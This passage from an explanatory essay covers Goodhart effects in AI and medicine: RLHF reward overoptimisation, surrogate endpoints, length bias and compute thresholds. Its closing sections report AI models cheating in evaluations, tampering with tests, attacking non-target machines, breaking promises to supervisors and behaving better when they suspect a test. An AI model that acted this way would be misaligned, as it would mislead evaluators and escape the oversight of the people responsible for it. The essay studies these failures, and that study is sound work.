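With 300,000 comparisons and *p* = 1/1,000, the second term is 6.4 nats, and this ceiling stops rising no matter how much further the policy moves. The bound doesn't predict a fall. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one, so their data provide little evidence about behaviour that the original policy would hardly ever produce.

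An alternative is to label the policy's current outputs and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a distance *d* into *k* such rounds would add *βd* ln *k* to the gold score, if *α* and *β* stayed the same throughout. With the illustrative numbers above, four rounds would more than double the gold-score gain at the distance where a single round peaks.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at that distance, and the proxy and gold curves were much closer together. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and a small gap remained under every variant they tried. Pooling the labels from all rounds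 worked better than using only those from the latest round.

The starting point of each round mattered a great deal, and returning to the original policy every time was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, it often failed to recover from damage done in earlier rounds, even with a better reward model. The prediction assumes short steps, and each of their rounds trained well past the peak, so this result doesn't quite refute it. But it suggests that a developer who notices the gap late can't always repair it by correcting the metric.

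The rise and fall also does not always occur. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used a model to pick the best of several generated images. Over all 398 prompts, judged accuracy was still rising at 32 images, and on the hard prompts it rose until about 120 images and then levelled off. Accuracy fell only on prompts for new objects, by 0.6 points between 20 and 32 images. These are mild tests, since even the best of 128 is less than 4 nats from the original model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a fall cannot occur when the metric is off only by a constant. It also lists other possible curves, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by a recovery.

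### Why the target can rise and then turn

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn geometrically. A policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and its total reward is a weighted sum of those coordinates. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to the direction in this space in which that reward grows fastest. The angle between the metric's direction and the target's measures how much they differ, and it is zero only if the metric and the target rank all policies identically.

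Training moves the point roughly in the metric's direction. The target rises too, as long as the angle between the metric's direction and the target's is below 90 degrees. Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid, because no policy can do something more than 100% of the time. From there it has to move along that face in whatever direction still raises the metric, which may lower the target.

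Suppose a delivery robot can vary two things between 0 and 1: the share *x* of parcels it delivers and the share *y* of customers it pesters for a rating. The metric is 2*x* + *y*. Customers dislike being pestered, so the target is 2*x* − *y*. The angle between the gradients of the metric and the target is about 53 degrees. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the metric is to increase *x* twice as fast as *y*, which takes the robot to *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5 and raises the target from 0 to 1.5. The robot has then delivered every parcel, so it can raise the metric further only by pestering more customers. When *y* reaches 1, the metric is at its maximum of 3 and the target has fallen to 1.

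The metric and the target always rose together in the first stretch of training, so data from that stretch alone would not have shown the later decline in the target. The target also becomes more likely to start falling as training goes on, because each new face the policy reaches turns it further from the direction that increases the metric fastest.

To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues built many small artificial worlds, such as grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and worlds with random transitions. In each, they drew a target reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make ten metrics at different distances from the target. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This shows that the pattern can occur without a language model or a learned metric, but the percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate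 of how often real reward models fail.

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping. Suppose the angle between the metric and the target is at most *θ*. Let *F* stand for a policy's action frequencies and ‖*R*<sub>M</sub>‖ for the fastest rate at which the metric can rise per unit of distance. Then training should stop at the first policy *π*<sub>i</sub> for which

$$\frac{M(\pi_{i+1})-M(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_M\rVert.$$

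The rule is to stop when the metric starts to rise too slowly for the distance covered. For the robot, the fastest possible rate is √5, or about 2.24. The metric rises at that rate along the first stretch, but at a rate of only 1 along the second. With *θ* at 53 degrees, the threshold is about 1.79, so the robot stops at *y* = 0.5, just before the target turns.

The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to stop as soon as any target within the angle might fall. For example, if customers in fact mildly liked the requests, so that the target was 2*x* + *y*/2, the robot would finish with 2.25 when it could have had 2.5.

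It also depends entirely on *θ*. An owner who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees would set the threshold at 0.76 and let the robot continue to the worse result. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. But the angle compares the two rewards over every state and action, including those the current policy never reaches. Judgements of ordinary behaviour can't bound it without some assumption about those unreached cases, so the original difficulty remains.

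### The attributes nobody mentioned

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider scarce resources as one limit on what a system can do. Their bleaker conclusion is that maximising an incomplete proxy can make things arbitrarily bad. This conclusion depends on Compactness, the condition that Neth criticises, and on premises about the world, the proxy and the optimiser.

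One example is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and because attention and screen space are limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. To raise revenue and engagement, the system first uses up the spare capacity, then lowers diversity and well-being. The total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5, and then drops to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero.

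This argument assumes that all the attributes draw on shared resources, so that cutting any one of them makes room for another. The proof that omitted attributes end at their minimum fails for any attribute that doesn't use resources the proxy needs. The argument also ignores dependence between attributes. For example, users may leave a miserable community, which would reduce revenue. The system then has an incentive to protect well-being, but only until more of it stops increasing revenue. New technology could also enlarge the pool of resources, and everything might improve for a while, but a system that kept optimising would still take resources away from the omitted attributes.

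The proxy must also omit at least one attribute. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare this with contracts between people, which are incomplete partly because some conditions are impossible to observe or to verify in court. Human contracts still work tolerably well because outside structures help fill the gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could also draw on such structures.

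The premise is also doubtful for a learned reward model, which scores whole answers and may respond to features that nobody listed. Even a small weight on an attribute can make a large difference. In the earlier example of happiness *x* and beauty *y*, 2ˣ + 2ʸ could be at most 20. If beauty can fall without limit, a system that maximises happiness alone will give up ten units of beauty for the last 0.07 of happiness and keep going, so total value also falls without limit. If the proxy gives beauty a tenth of the weight of happiness, the system settles at a total of about 5.0, against a best possible 6.6. The theorem applies to attributes with zero weight, not to those with small weights.

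Designers can also add an attribute to the objective once they see it getting worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if people keep redirecting the system to the attributes that matter most at the time, and if the system wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for them to react and doesn't resist the changes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that a designer can patch any failure once somebody has identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They prove a lower bound on the information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain. This bound grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and as the probability that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome falls.

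The difficulty depends on the numbers assumed. Rewards in Marklund and colleagues' model run from −1 to 1. If the safety threshold is 0.5, an agent with an irrelevant goal scores about 0.01, and the chance of achieving any particular outcome is at most one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit, so human ratings alone could hardly supply that many. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, and language models learn from far more human text than that. Marklund and colleagues have much larger amounts of information in mind. Their main theorem also assumes, unrealistically, that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption only for groups of outcomes that all have the same value.

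The remaining premise is *unlimited optimisation*, meaning that the system pushes the proxy as high as it will go. Real training runs stop, and in the recommender example nearly every stopping point before the end leaves people better off than they were at the start. Marklund and colleagues prove something similar in their own model. Under a mild condition, however little information a proxy may carry about what people want, some proxy optimised to a limited degree is better than having no agent. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that proxy or how far to optimise it.

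Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that stopping early isn't always safe. A wasteful system may destroy a great deal of well-being in its first moments for a trivial gain in revenue, in which case the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off before it does anything.

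## Metrics that correlate with the target without driving it

Stopping early helps only if raising the metric improves the target at first. Turning a barometer's needle towards "fair" doesn't improve the weather, however far you turn it, even though the needle usually matches the weather. A correlation describes how two quantities move together when nobody interferes with either. To predict how changing one will affect the other, we need to know what causes what.

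### Four structures behind one correlation

Suppose a metric and a target both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Several arrangements of causes would produce that figure:

- The metric causes the target. Practice makes a pianist more skilled, so more hours of practice mean more skill.
- The target causes the metric. Pupils who understand a subject get higher marks, but a teacher who simply adds marks to their papers doesn't improve their understanding.
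- A common cause drives both. Older children have bigger feet and know more words, but bigger shoes won't teach a child to read.
- The metric causes the target, but the means of raising it has side effects. Longer sleep makes people more alert, and a sleeping pill lengthens sleep, but the pill may also leave them groggy.

| Structure | Change in the target when someone raises the metric by 1 |
|---|---|
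| Metric causes target | +0.6 |
| Target causes metric | 0 |
| Common cause | 0 |
| Metric causes target, with a side effect that costs 1 | −0.4 |

The last row assumes that nobody was taking the pill when researchers measured the correlation. In all four cases, an existing candidate whose metric is one unit higher has an expected target 0.6 units higher, so selection works equally well. Success at picking high scorers is therefore no evidence that training to raise the score will raise the target.

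Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three interventions that produce causal Goodhart effects. A regulator can set the metric directly, as a teacher does by adding marks. A regulator can also change something between the target and the metric. For instance, if a teacher hands pupils the answers, their marks no longer depend on what they understand. Finally, a regulator can change a common cause of the target and the metric, as a teacher does by drilling test-taking skill before two exams. This may well improve the target, but it weakens the target's correlation with the metric.

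All of this can happen even when someone understands the causes correctly. A person who understands a valley's winds perfectly can use that knowledge to place windmills, but building enough of them will change the winds.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine has an exact theory of this problem because clinical trials often can't run long enough to measure deaths. Researchers instead measure a surrogate endpoint, something that responds sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) defined a surrogate by requiring that a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on it also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. This is stricter than requiring a good enough correlation between the two endpoints, which many researchers at the time thought was sufficient.

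Let *x* be the treatment a patient receives, *S* the history of the surrogate up to time *t*, and *λ* the rate at which surviving patients die at time *t*. Prentice's two working criteria are

$$\lambda(t \mid S, x) = \lambda(t \mid S), \qquad \lambda(t \mid S) \neq \lambda(t).$$

The second criterion is that the surrogate predicts death, which a correlation can establish. The first is much more demanding. It requires that once we know a patient's surrogate history, also knowing their treatment doesn't improve our estimate of their risk of death. This fails if a treatment affects survival by any route that bypasses the surrogate, as when a cancer drug shrinks tumours but poisons some patients.

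A surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Prentice expected that blood pressure might work as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

The criterion is also hard to satisfy. Prentice considered whether trials of breast-cancer screening could count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women inside it had equal risk. Checking whether a definition meets both requirements takes data on deaths as well as diagnoses.

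### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that has a positive average effect on the outcome and still make the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) calls this the surrogate paradox and proposes conditions that researchers can test on observed data to rule it out.

Side effects are one way to get the paradox, but it can also arise without them. Suppose the surrogate has three levels and survival depends on nothing else:

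| Level of surrogate | Survival at that level | Share of untreated patients | Share of treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Medium | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| High | 80% | 10% | 70% |

If we score the levels 0, 1 and 2, treatment raises the average surrogate from 0.9 to 1.5. Patients with higher surrogates survive more often on the whole, and the correlation is positive in both groups. But treatment lowers survival from 81% to 75%, because it moves most patients past the best level.

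This example satisfies both of Prentice's criteria. They ensure that a difference between treatments will show up in the surrogate, but not that it will be in the right direction. A surrogate with only two levels is safer, because if the criteria hold and patients at the upper level survive more often, a treatment that puts more patients at that level must improve survival. Randomising treatment doesn't remove the paradox, since a randomised trial of this drug would correctly find that it raises the surrogate.

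### The CAST trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, people often have premature beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats very effectively, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would prevent deaths.

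The trial enrolled patients between six days and two years after a heart attack if a portable monitor recorded at least six premature beats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and continued only with those whose premature beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore improved the metric for everyone in the comparison.

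The organisers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. According to Journal Watch's final count, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, while other heart problems killed 17 and 5 respectively. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting or needing a pacemaker, were about equally common in both groups, so even careful monitoring of milder harms might not have revealed the danger.

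CAST shows that the drugs did more harm than good in these patients, but not whether premature beats contribute to sudden death. The beats may be mainly a sign of damaged heart muscle, which also causes sudden death, in which case suppressing them would not have helped. Or suppressing them may have helped a little while the drugs did greater damage in another way. The investigators could not identify the mechanism behind the extra deaths.

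*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the warning against flecainide to many heart conditions that CAST never studied. Prentice's point about surrogates applies here too, because a surrogate's failure, like its success, depends on the treatment and the patients.

### Why reward models favour long answers

Informativeness tends to make answers both longer and more appealing to people, so a reward model can predict people's choices fairly well from word count. A policy can then raise its score by writing more without being more informative. Gao and colleagues use this as their example of a causal Goodhart effect, and expected it to look much like ordinary selection error in their experiments. If so, one could not tell from the shape of a gold-score curve that length was the cause.

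In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained through reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preference data, then compared answers from before and after training within narrow length bands. On questions from the WebGPT data, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained within those bands. The share was 27% for general conversation and 53% for technical questions, where answers had less room to get longer.

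Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. On the WebGPT questions, policies trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for policies trained on the real reward model. On conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%. Training for length must have changed more than length, however, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons with an average of 141 tokens, while the policy trained for length won 56% with just 118. The results therefore don't show that the reward models contributed only longer answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving far from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. Language models also judged the comparisons in place of people, and they may have a length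 bias of their own.

GPT-4, when used as a judge, seems to prefer longer answers for the information they add rather than for their length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had it compare ordinary answers with the same answers repeated three times, and the repeated versions lost more often than they won. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. Some reward models rely more on length itself. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

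To measure how much length affects a reward model's score, someone has to change the length of an answer and nothing else. A language model can do the rewriting, but it will also correct typos and tidy the formatting, which may raise the score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice. They would have a model shorten a long answer, then lengthen the short version, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. Both rewrites have had their typos corrected, so the effect of those corrections cancels out. The method assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to that of length. The first assumption could fail if a model introduces errors when it lengthens an answer but not when it shortens one.

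### Removing the length bias

Correcting for length works well when people only read the score. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), controlling for length in AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of chat models, raises its agreement with a ranking based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. Correcting the reward that trains a policy is harder, because the correction changes the training and can have side effects.

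Efforts to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can overcorrect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 170 words and longer versions of about 480. An older model scored the long versions higher. Several newer models scored them lower, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

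Optimization pressure can also shift from one trait to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty for every token it wrote. The penalty shortened answers as intended, and the strongest version cut the average from 204 tokens to 170. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty caused neither problem.

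A likely reason is that hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" add length, and reward models already tend to score them lower. In Prentice's terms, the penalty affected the target in a way that measuring length alone would not have shown. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without replacing it with another or lowering the true reward.

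At least one correction for length seems to work. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter model, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a reward rescaled to discourage needless length, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens and the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This is good evidence that chat scores can improve a great deal without longer answers. It would be more convincing with measurements of confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking alongside length.

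### Training compute and dangerous capability

Laws that regulate the most advanced AI models need a way to identify them, and nobody can measure dangerous capability before a model exists. Several laws use training compute instead, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For a typical language model this is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

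The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, and assess and reduce the risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face its heaviest duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10<sup>26</sup>. Llama 3.1 exceeds the European threshold but neither of the American ones.

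Compute is a better proxy for capability than a metric that only correlates with it, because compute partly causes capability. More compute allows a larger model or more training data, and both make the model better at predicting text. This relation has held across many orders of magnitude of compute, and better prediction usually improves performance on other tasks. Compute is more loosely linked to dangerous capability, which also depends on what is in the data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, reflected this by setting a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models but 10<sup>23</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

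Better algorithms weaken the relation between training compute and capability over time. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance had been halving about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a December 2023 model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations using about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, roughly one twenty-third as many. Across the interval, the fraction ranges from about a sixth to less than a hundredth. The estimate used data only up to 2023 and measured text prediction, so these figures are a rough guide to the effect on capability.

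Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, loosens the relation further, because the small model benefits from the computing that went into its teacher. The EU's Act counts the computing that generates synthetic data, but this adds little to the total. Generating ten billion tokens with a model the size of Llama 3.1 takes about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, around one five-thousandth of what Meta used to train it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on examples produced with its larger R1 model, and the result was better at reasoning than the same small model trained instead with extensive reinforcement learning.

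Models can also use more compute when they answer, for instance by reasoning at length or making many attempts. In 2023, Epoch AI researchers estimated that using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer could make up for about ten times less training compute. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count this later use. Two models with the same training compute may therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a user who can run them with a lot of compute.

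For the same reasons, a law that limited compute would probably slow the growth of capability without stopping it. Developers would have more reason to invest in the other causes of capability, even if they weren't trying to stay just below the limit.

### A threshold as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter because it is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it to some extent. They argue that compute should determine which models get a closer look, and that evaluations of the models themselves should determine which safeguards they need. On this view, compute doesn't have to correlate very strongly with risk. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and the tests can show that the model is harmless.

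This defence is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is required to look at them. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. DeepSeek's R1 supports that concern. By the formula above, training its base model took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the European threshold, yet R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming.

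The EU's compute threshold works more like a first filter than California's does. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's definition of a frontier model depends only on compute. A state department has to recommend updates each year, but only the legislature can make them.

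Changing the threshold won't fully solve the problem either. If the EU lowered it to 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to keep up with the estimated progress in algorithms, it would cover models like Meta's Llama 2. The largest version took about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train in 2023 and is far weaker than a model that a good developer could now train with the same amount of compute.

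## Systems that respond to being measured

A model can influence a test of its behaviour, but not how much compute went into training it. A capable model can read the instructions, look through the files it finds and sometimes work out how the evaluators will score it, and this can change how it behaves.

Repeating the test doesn't expose the resulting errors, as it would if they were random noise. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of all the programs a system could write. A system that chose programs at random would get undeserved credit 1% of the time, but a system that can tell which programs the grader wrongly accepts may get it every time.

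Systems can exploit a grader for different reasons. Three coding agents might get identical scores on a set of automatic tests by switching off the difficult ones. The first does it out of habit, because it was rewarded in training. The second does whatever it expects the grader to reward. The third does it only when it thinks nobody is testing its conduct. Telling all three that the grader now penalises the trick would stop the second agent but not the first. Telling them that someone is checking their conduct would stop the third.

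### Loopholes that training rewards

Training can reinforce a loophole even if the model has no information that a grader exists. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Rogero, 2026), recounts a harmless case from OpenAI. A reward model that the company built to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and models trained with it mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train newer models, which developed the same tendency.

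The same process can reinforce cheating. If an agent passes a coding test by tampering with it, training makes tampering more likely, just as it would make an honest solution more likely. Rogero reports that some OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for over two months before a crash in July 2026 revealed what they were doing. OpenAI closed the holes and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to use the system. They later broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers to a test.

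When measuring capability, it doesn't matter why a system cheats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judges cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not by whether the model understood the rules. An innocent misreading inflates a score as much as a deliberate trick does. Both also make comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended scores lower than one that doesn't. NIST cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of the answers, performance fell by about 15%. The difference between a misreading and a deliberate trick does matter a great deal when measuring honesty.

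### What the AI Security Institute found

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. It may hack, but only within set limits. The study counts an action as cheating if it goes outside those limits, or breaks an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The sample was 475 runs for each of five models, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026).

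All the models tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not targets, and probed the test software for the answer. On one task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

AISI found these attempts with a language model that read the full record of each run. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

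When AISI asked models whether they had done anything forbidden or suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They may not have been lying, since they often described the action as permitted and may have misunderstood the limits. But an evaluator who relied on their answers would have missed much of the cheating.

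The other method was to read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down while they work. This reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question. In some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. These results exclude two OpenAI models whose full reasoning AISI couldn't see. They also may not generalise, since 72% of cheating episodes on a benchmark Rogero cites did include an explicit rationale. A chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating is weak evidence of honesty, though one that does mention it can be good evidence of cheating.

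AISI saw no clear relation between capability and cheating across five models, and concluded that training methods have a large influence. Five models are too few to rule out a relation. Two of the other studies in Rogero's overview found that more capable models cheated more, each with an exception for one developer's models, and another found that more capable models cheated less.

### Asking models not to cheat

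The amount of cheating also depends on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved 26.1% of the tasks without cheating, so 37% of the passes involved cheating.

An earlier NIST audit found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. Kouremetis describes the true level as an order of magnitude worse than such audits suggested. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because NIST's is a share of all logs and the 37% is a share of passes. As a share of all runs, the cheated passes alone come to about 15%, which is still about fifty times NIST's figure. Better detection may not explain the whole difference, because the models and the test set-up may also have differed.

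The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it. The cheating methods also changed, with fewer web searches and more probing of the test infrastructure. An evaluator who had checked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

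### Aiming at the grader

A model that tries to please its grader and a model that does what its developers intend will behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so we can't tell them apart by watching them in ordinary conditions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues instead changed what models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour causally depends on those beliefs.

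Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt wasn't reliable, because some models recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the side they thought the testers wanted. So Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the models. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, set in a world where the belief was true. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never showed an AI acting on the belief, so that the model could not just imitate an example.

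Each experiment used two copies of a model. One copy learned that the grader rewards some feature *f*, such as double quotation marks in code, while users prefer the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is how often the first copy produces *f*, and *p*<sub>2</sub> how often the second does, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

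A positive value means that behaviour follows the grader. The logarithms keep the measure usable when a rate is so close to 0% or 100% that it has little room to move. Setting users' preferences against the grader's matters because a model told only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing and change its style to serve them.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of an open-weight model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. It was less accurate for the user-pleasing version on three other sets of tasks, where that version slightly favoured the grader.

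They then applied it to four stages of the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on the model grew as training went on, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three against each other instead, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at learning from documents. The size of the increase varied, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

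Another experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the task only by using it.

| Belief from the documents | Early version breaks its promise | Late version breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

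By the formula above, Δ is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one, which means the belief about the grader doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 later. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

If a test had made the models think that honesty was being rewarded, an evaluator would have ranked the late version as more honest, by 9% to 24%. When the models held the opposite belief, the late version broke its promise more than twice as often as the early one. A metric can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order for some of the situations that matter, even if it counts broken promises correctly.

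Learning to cheat can also make a model more reward-seeking in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open-weight models on coding tasks where they learned to tamper with the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with their original versions on a choice of coding style unrelated to tampering. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

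These experiments give good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, but less evidence of how common it is. The o3 results come from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. Training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their recipe extensively before it worked reliably, so finding no effect in a new model wouldn't show that the model was free of reward-seeking.

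### Behaving differently under test

A model can also behave differently when it believes it is being tested, whatever it expects the test to reward. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) added one line to the instructions for a planted test, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Its successor, Fable 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it.

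The difference this could make to a measurement depends on how often a model thinks it is in a test. If that share is *q*, and Fable 5.2's two rates hold for the two states of belief, the overall cheating rate is

$$7\%\times q + 34\%\times(1-q).$$

Suppose the model suspects a test in 90% of evaluation runs but only 10% of real ones. Evaluators would then measure 9.7%, while users would experience 31.3%. The 34% probably already includes some runs in which the model suspected a test without the extra line.

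The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it "very tentative". The line told the model about a test, but it may also have worked as a hint to behave well.

OpenAI has evidence that hints about a test's purpose affect agents more than being told they are in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved performance in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

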